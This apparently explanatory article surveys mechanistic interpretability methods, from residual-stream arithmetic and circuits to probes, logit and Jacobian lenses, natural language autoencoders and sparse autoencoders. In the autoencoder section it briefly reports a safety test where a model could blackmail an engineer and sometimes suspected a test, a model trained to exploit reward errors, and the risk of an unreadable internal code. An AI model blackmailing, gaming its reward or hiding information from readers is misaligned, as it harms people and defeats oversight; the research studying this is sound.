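# Interpreting neural networks in four steps: recording activations, isolating features, finding patterns and testing causes

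## What are the four steps, and what do they work on?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training process adjusts repeatedly until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process but not the procedure that the trained network carries out, and they usually don't know what that procedure is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding a network: a researcher must know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it.

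Interpreting a neural network often takes four steps. Researchers record the numbers the network computes on a set of inputs, then isolate parts of those numbers that seem to mean something. They look for patterns in how the parts connect from layer to layer, then change a part to see whether the output changes as they predicted. The approach developed in work on networks that classify images and is now used mostly on transformers, the design behind the GPT, Gemini and Claude language models.

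### One token's path through a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model makes its prediction from the last position, which holds "is". This is the only position with access to the whole prompt, because each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model called Gaperon, which has 32 layers and keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. Recording that vector after every layer gives about 131,000 numbers per token, not counting anything inside the layers.

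The model first looks up the row for "is" in the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This row is the same in every sentence, so by itself it supports only crude guesses. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with no layers could at best reproduce how often one word follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Some models also add a code for the token's position at this point, but newer ones typically build position into the attention calculation instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

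The fetched embedding row becomes the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head first compares the vector at "is" with the vector at every position up to and including its own, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of those vectors in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language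 Models*, slightly simplified:

head output at position i = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the residual vector at position j, a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. A head with most of its weight on "France" would bring information about France to the position of "is". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the example of "bank", which is ambiguous until attention heads bring in information from the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish".

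The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, and also called the feed-forward block) comes after attention and works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual vector's entries and passes it through a non-linear function, which in the simplest version turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by that neuron's activation and adds the results to the stream. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector with a vector attached. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This crowding is one motive for the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more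 features than they have dimensions.

At the end the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and one can ask how much each component put in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream has only two dimensions, that the unembedding matrix holds (0.5, 2) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Rome", and that the model has a single head and a single MLP block:

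| Source | Adds to the stream | Adds to the "Paris" logit | Adds to the "Rome" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| MLP block | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total | (2, 3) | 7 | 5 |

The score for "Paris" is higher by 2, which would mean a probability of about 88 per cent if these were the only two words. The head supplies most of the "Paris" score. Real transformers rescale the vector before each block and before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. The table also counts only direct contributions. The head's output was part of the MLP block's input, so some of the 2.5 in the third row may be due to the head, and the table doesn't show how much.

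### From neurons to circuits

The vectors in that table are activations. An activation is a number or vector that a network computes at some internal point for a given input, like the (0, 2) from the attention head. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The obvious way to study a neuron is therefore to find which inputs raise its activation, and from 2009 onwards a series of papers did this for image networks. Some researchers collected the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly. Others synthesised a picture by adjusting it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, then examined the result.

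These pictures showed neurons one at a time. In March 2020 a group then at OpenAI proposed to study the connections as well. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a claim they named universality.

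A direction is a weighted combination of the entries in an activation vector. One measures how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If a model had a direction for furriness, text about cats should score high on it. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. There is no reason to favour single entries in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same behaviour with different numbers in every entry. MLP neurons are somewhat more likely to be meaningful individually, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

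A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. Curves are the standard example. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding as the next in the family started. They also set a replacement's weights by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and it behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for the curve feature, but other neurons in the same network were much harder to match to a single feature. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called polysemantic. The word "feature" has no agreed formal definition, and Sharkey and colleagues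 count this among the field's most significant open questions.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector takes input from earlier features that detect wheels at the bottom of the input window and car windows at the top. A motif is a pattern of connection that recurs in several places. The same network recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other for three layers and then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The essay calls this arrangement "unioning over cases", and someone who knows it can look for it wherever a network has to treat two different things alike.

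The evidence for universality was weaker. Four well-known image networks had both curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, but Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They described all three of their claims as speculative, and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. Elhage's group, at Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers the following year, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks.

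Claims about circuits can be proved wrong, which is a great strength. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change a weight or an activation inside the network and then measure the output. For instance, in a technique called activation patching, they can run the model on "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from that run into the run on the prompt about France, and check whether "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris".

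### What each step takes in and hands on

| Step | Takes in | Hands on | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | A set of inputs and a choice of points in the network | Activations for every input | "This varies with the input" |
| Isolating features | Recorded activations | Candidate features, usually with labels | "This part means X" |
| Finding patterns | Candidate features from several layers and the links between them | A proposed circuit or motif | "These parts work together" |
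| Testing causes | A proposed part or circuit and a prediction about it | A measured change in the output | "This part causes that output" |

The claims in the last column are easy to confuse. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish them using a case from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic isolated a candidate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its activation rose for references to the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. This showed that the activation varied with the input, but a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have responded the same way. The researchers then checked what produced the strongest activations and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge did, which supports labeling the feature with that name.

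A model that predicts text well could contain quantities that track things in the world without using them in the way their labels suggest, so researchers have to intervene to test what those quantities do. When researchers fixed the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive the output, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, in which the activation never gets near that value. It also doesn't show that parts of the model work together, because the researchers didn't have to trace what feeds this feature or which later components respond to it.

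### Other ways to divide the work

These four steps are one way to divide the work, and published accounts differ. Sharkey and colleagues use three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. They don't list recording separately, since most ways of decomposing a network start from recorded activations. Their description step covers both labelling the parts and finding the relations between them. It also includes some interventions, because switching a part off can show what it does. They validate a description by testing whether it makes good predictions, which a researcher can do without intervening, for example by using the description to construct an input that fools the network.

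The closest published match to the four steps is a 2026 review by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, which sorts methods into representation visualization, representation disentanglement, causal intervention and circuit tracking. The first two correspond to recording and isolating, but the review puts intervention before circuits because the automated methods it describes use interventions to build a circuit. They remove connections one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output too much. *Zoom In* instead identifies circuits by reading weights and tests them afterwards. Finding a pattern and testing it are thus much less distinct than a numbered list suggests.

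Other schemes differ in purpose. Zhang and colleagues locate the components behind a behaviour, steer them, and improve the model, so they use intervention for repair as well as testing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, make only one distinction in the nature of the methods, between those that observe a network and those that alter it. They also note that most studies cover only part of the work. Cirillo and colleagues likewise describe projects that go straight from visualization to intervention without trying to isolate features.

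In practice, researchers repeat the steps. If a prediction fails, they have to revise either the hypothesis or the way they split up the network, and the failure alone doesn't show which is at fault. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely make this loop explicit and instead present only the final description.

Going back to earlier steps matters because their errors carry into later ones. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the one connection between them amounts to 25 that nobody can consider separately. A search for patterns that starts from such neurons has to work with these mixed connections. The choice of inputs can also cause problems from the first step. A common tool for isolating features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild recorded activations from a few active units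 at a time. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good unit for the refusal of harmful requests, while training on chat-formatted text did produce one. With the first kind of autoencoder, refusal would be missing from the list of candidate features and from any circuit drawn from that list, and an experimenter would have no unit to switch off to test its role.

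## How are activations recorded and read?

While a network runs, the software normally discards each activation once no later layer needs it. To keep a copy, researchers attach a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network, such as the MLP block in layer 12, finishes its calculation. The hook saves that part's output, and the forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) continues as before. A hook can also replace the output with a different vector, so researchers can use hooks for interventions too.

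The most common place to record is the residual stream after each layer, since everything that one layer passes to the next goes through it. To find out which component wrote something to the stream, researchers also save the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP blocks, and some save the activation of every MLP neuron. The volume adds up quickly. These are the figures for a model like Gaperon, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, at two bytes per number:

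| Site | Numbers per token | Storage per token | Storage for a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes | 8 terabytes |
| Residual stream, all layers | 131,072 | 262 kilobytes | 262 terabytes |
| MLP neurons, all layers | 524,288 | 1 megabyte | 1,049 terabytes |

The last row assumes the typical fourfold width for MLP blocks. Storage for attention weights is harder to plan because a head compares each position with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of weights.

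Few projects keep a complete record. Researchers can save one layer, sample a few positions from each text, or store nothing and rerun the model whenever they need its activations. A partial record can leave out what researchers are looking for, just as the autoencoders missed refusal because of their training text, and researchers couldn't tell from the record that anything was missing. Repeating a finding on another layer and another dataset is a precaution that takes fairly little effort.

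### Which inputs activate a unit

The simplest way to read the record is to pick a unit, such as a neuron, sort the inputs by how strongly they activated it, and look for something the top ones have in common. The top inputs usually share several properties, and the unit may be responding to any of them. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a neuron in an image classifier whose top pictures showed baseballs. The pictures alone couldn't show whether it was responding to balls or just to stripes.

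Their alternative was to synthesise a picture. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the neuron's activation, and adjusts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. After many repetitions the picture is full of whatever the neuron responds to, which in this case was stripes. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce a fine, noisy texture that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes survive. The result still doesn't look like a real photograph, and it is best read alongside real examples. The method transfers poorly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

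Since single neurons are often polysemantic, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to whole activation vectors in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They took one vector from each of a million images, arranged the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into a grid, and synthesised a picture for the average vector in each cell. The map can show which visual patterns a classifier associates with a class, including the wrong ones. One picture that counted towards "great white shark" resembled a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the photograph a great white shark.

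Class activation mapping (CAM) has a similar name but a different purpose, which is to mark the regions of an image that raised the score for a class. In an image network, unit k has an activation f(k, x, y) at every location (x, y). Suppose the network averages each unit over all locations and then computes the score for class c with one weight w(c, k) per unit. The map is then

M(c, x, y) = sum over k of w(c, k) · f(k, x, y)

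A later version, Grad-CAM, also works for networks without that final averaging step. It replaces w(c, k) with an average gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if unit k's activation rose slightly, and it sets negative values in the map to zero. A map for "dog" might be brightest over the animal's head, which shows where the evidence was but not whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the collar.

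Top-activating examples remain a standard tool for interpreting language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described their best-known failure, found in a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often had an obvious theme, but in a different dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could have a different theme that looked just as convincing. Any one dataset contains only some of the inputs that could activate a neuron, so the top examples partly reflect what the dataset is about. Researchers can guard against this by searching several datasets, looking at inputs that activate the neuron moderately as well as strongly, and checking whether the proposed label predicts the neuron's activation on new text.

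### Probes, and the gap between presence and use

Top examples are useful when nobody knows what a unit represents. If a researcher already has a property in mind, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, a probe is more direct. A linear probe has the formula

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded activation, w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the result to a probability. The researcher fits w and b on activations with known labels, then measures the probe's accuracy on new ones. A simpler method, which requires no fitting, sets w to the average activation for past-tense sentences minus the average for the rest.

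High accuracy shows that a probe can recover the property from the activation. It doesn't show that the network has worked the property out, because a flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may have done much of the computation itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). The network can't have learned labels made up afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which word goes with which label. The gap in accuracy between the real task and the random one, which they named selectivity, is a better guide than accuracy alone. Many of the probes then in common use had low selectivity.

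A control task doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds in its activations. Average word length differs between languages, so a probe could predict it from activations that represent only which language a text is in, even if the network never uses word length. Only an intervention along the probe's direction can test whether the network uses it.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

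A probe needs labels and covers one property at a time. A lens needs no labels, because it translates an activation into the model's own vocabulary. The earliest is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. We can apply the lens, without the rescaling, to the invented two-dimensional model from the previous section. After the embedding, the stream is (1, 0), which gives "Paris" a score of 0.5 and "Rome" a score of 1. After the attention head adds (0, 2), the scores are 4.5 and 3. The lens therefore shows that the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris" at the attention head and remained "Paris" afterwards.

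The logit lens works only if a direction means the same thing at every depth. Suppose an early layer marks Paris with the first number in the stream and later layers move that mark to the second. For the early vector (2, 0), the logit lens would give "Paris" 1 and "Rome" 2, wrongly ranking Rome first. If we first move the mark to the second number, as the later layers do, the vector becomes (0, 2) and the scores are 4 for "Paris" and 2 for "Rome".

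The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a way to calculate this kind of correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July of that year. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities, each of which records how much one output number changes when one input number rises by a tiny amount. For every layer ℓ the researchers computed

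J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The average covers a thousand texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

Averaging over texts separates what an activation tends to make the model say from its effect in one particular context. Including later positions also matters. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of Michael Jordan. When a model reads "Jordan", its MLP blocks look up facts about him, including basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may appear later, so a measure that covers later positions is more likely to detect it. The reviewer attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions.

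The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a correction for each layer, but it trains the readout to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that the model answered with "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", which is the order one would expect the model to follow in working out the answer.

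A more systematic comparison of the three lenses used six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this step best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word also disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting either of the other lenses' directions for it. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network, so a lens that predicts the output well may still be poor at revealing the steps that lead to it.

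### What the Jacobian lens has shown so far

Under the J-lens, each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. In the workspace paper, Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that one can rebuild from a few of these directions (usually up to 25) its J-space component. This component never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. They argue that it nevertheless carries most of what the model can report and reason with flexibly.

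The researchers' main tool was swapping two concepts in the model's activations. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. They measured how far the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

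Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to compute the number. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that did not start from the lens. The researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, much as for a simple probe, and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately:

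| Task | J-space share of the vector's variance | Success with lens directions | Success with the J-space component | Success with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question | 10–15% | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Success in the first row means that the new item reached the model's top five outputs, and success in the second means that the new answer ranked first. The remainder contains most of the vector but has much less effect. When the researchers also held the J-space at its original values, so that later layers couldn't write the concept back into it, the success rates in the last column fell to zero in the first row and 6 per cent in the second. An ordinary probe would have drawn mostly on the remainder, so these figures show how large the gap is between the information present in the vector and the information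 the model uses, at least for these tasks.

Other tests show that a readout can be correct and still irrelevant to what the model is doing. In one, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. An empty readout is also weak evidence that the model lacks a piece of information. When the model broke lines of text at the correct width, it must have been tracking their length somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens until a question required the count.

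Models also have some control over this space. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens at several layers. Things the model was told not to think about appeared in the lens about as often as things that were merely mentioned. Deleting the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

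The phrase "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences. One can accept the experiments without accepting the analogy. The invited reviewer takes roughly this view, finding the evidence for a shared working memory compelling but leaving the comparison with the brain to others.

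The reviewer also replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, but on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so a simpler explanation could still hold for those prompts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and the reviewer expects it to miss important concepts and produce many false positives. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models and notes that swaps on smaller models are easy to overdo.

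A newcomer to the field got a much worse result on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's actual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. This is weak evidence against the method, because the Jacobian lens is also poor at next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5. It also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is stronger evidence because its average covers later positions. Neither measure tests whether the lens can find an intermediate step that the model leaves unspoken. Still, it is probably unsafe to assume the lens works on a small model without checking it there first.

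Some of the limits are built into the method. In roughly the first third of the network the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing readable or the lens fails to read them. The readout is also just a list of words, which doesn't show how the words relate to each other. And because each direction belongs to a single token, "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". To read whole words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens, which derives a direction for a word by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear. On two-step questions whose intermediate concept was several tokens long, it still worked where the J-lens mostly failed. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

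### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. The autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

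The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description and has a placeholder token in the middle. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the recorded activation, scaled by a constant, and the verbalizer writes the description one token at a time. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from this text alone. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its vector at the last token into the reconstruction.

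Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training signal comes from the reconstruction alone. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes one or more descriptions z.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector AR(z), and the software calculates the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖².
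4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a small distance, and ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's output closer to h.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

For instance, if always guessing the mean activation gave an average squared error of 0.4 and the reconstructions had an error of 0.08, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 0.8. Perfect reconstruction would give an FVE of 1.

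This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle learn a code that people can't read. In early runs, the text sometimes became gibberish while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text, then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary. This warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

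To check whether the descriptions carried information outside their plain meaning, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then passed the altered versions to the reconstructor. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning. The researchers also tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew roughly what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Results improved during training for three Claude models, though not always by much. On a classification task, the score for descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are better for tracking progress during training than for showing that the method reveals anything new.

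The most serious weakness of the descriptions is their substantial rate of false statements, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. In a typical error, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims are at least related to the input. This is probably because the reconstructor can still produce roughly the right vector from a wrong chronicle of the right dynasty, so training penalizes the verbalizer only slightly for inventing one.

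A reader can check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such check for claims about what the model is planning or suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect signs that a claim is true, and found that claims recurring in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They measured both patterns on claims about the input, and we can only assume that the patterns also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

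Descriptions can also leave out things that matter. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of the tokens right beside those statements didn't mention the suspicion. What descriptions leave out can also depend on the layer. For a model trained to exploit known errors in its reward system, an autoencoder trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that named this motive. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only some of the specific habits that resulted from it.

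Anthropic has used these descriptions in safety audits of new models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and then testing the resulting hypothesis by other means. In one example, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a line of verse that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers replaced the rabbit and its rhymes in the description with a mouse and its rhymes, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. About half the time the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". This supports the part of the description about the planned rhyme, even though the quotation was invented.

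## How are features isolated?

Even a complete recording of activations leaves researchers with many units that they can't match to a single concept. One polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. When Olah and colleagues examined a picture synthesised to activate it, they found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle feature that cats and cars share. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a high activation could indicate any of the four.

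One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them again. Olah and colleagues suggested that this mixing occurs because it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still determine which is present.

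### The superposition hypothesis

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings for others.

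In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to store features this way. They invented data whose features they knew in advance. Each input x was a list of numbers, one per feature, and each number was zero with a fixed probability. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

h = W · x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

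Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were absent. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

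The case of three features in two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

We store an input by adding up the directions of its active features. We read a feature back by measuring how far the stored vector extends along that feature's direction.

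| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes all of it. When two are active, both come out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any of the three contain more than one. If each is present half the time, that share rises to 57 per cent, and the network may do better to give A and B a dimension each and drop C.

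The toy networks also tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, which fits the example of cars and dogs in InceptionV1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that a larger version with 1,000 features tended to represent more frequent features better. These experiments started from a known list of features, though, and nobody has such a list for a language model. They show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much would carry over to real networks.

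Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent such neurons by training networks in which very few neurons could activate at once, in some cases only one, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four kinds of text are equally common, each kind has its own correct next word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the network can predict that kind's next word correctly but must give equal probability to three words for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the network always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. After these results, the group turned to decomposing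 the activations of networks that were already trained.

### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers can try to recover the list from many activations. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. In autumn 2023, Bricken and colleagues approached it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). More powerful methods existed, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these could recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP block, so it is less likely to recover such information.

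Training works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on text and record an activation x at a chosen site.
2. The encoder turns x into a longer list of latent activations, f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc).
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation, x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent.
4. The software calculates the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of all f(i)), and adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce it.

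The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes latent activations towards zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents directly (the L0 penalty), but that number stays the same when a weight changes by a tiny amount, so it provides no gradient for training. Training could also halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one.

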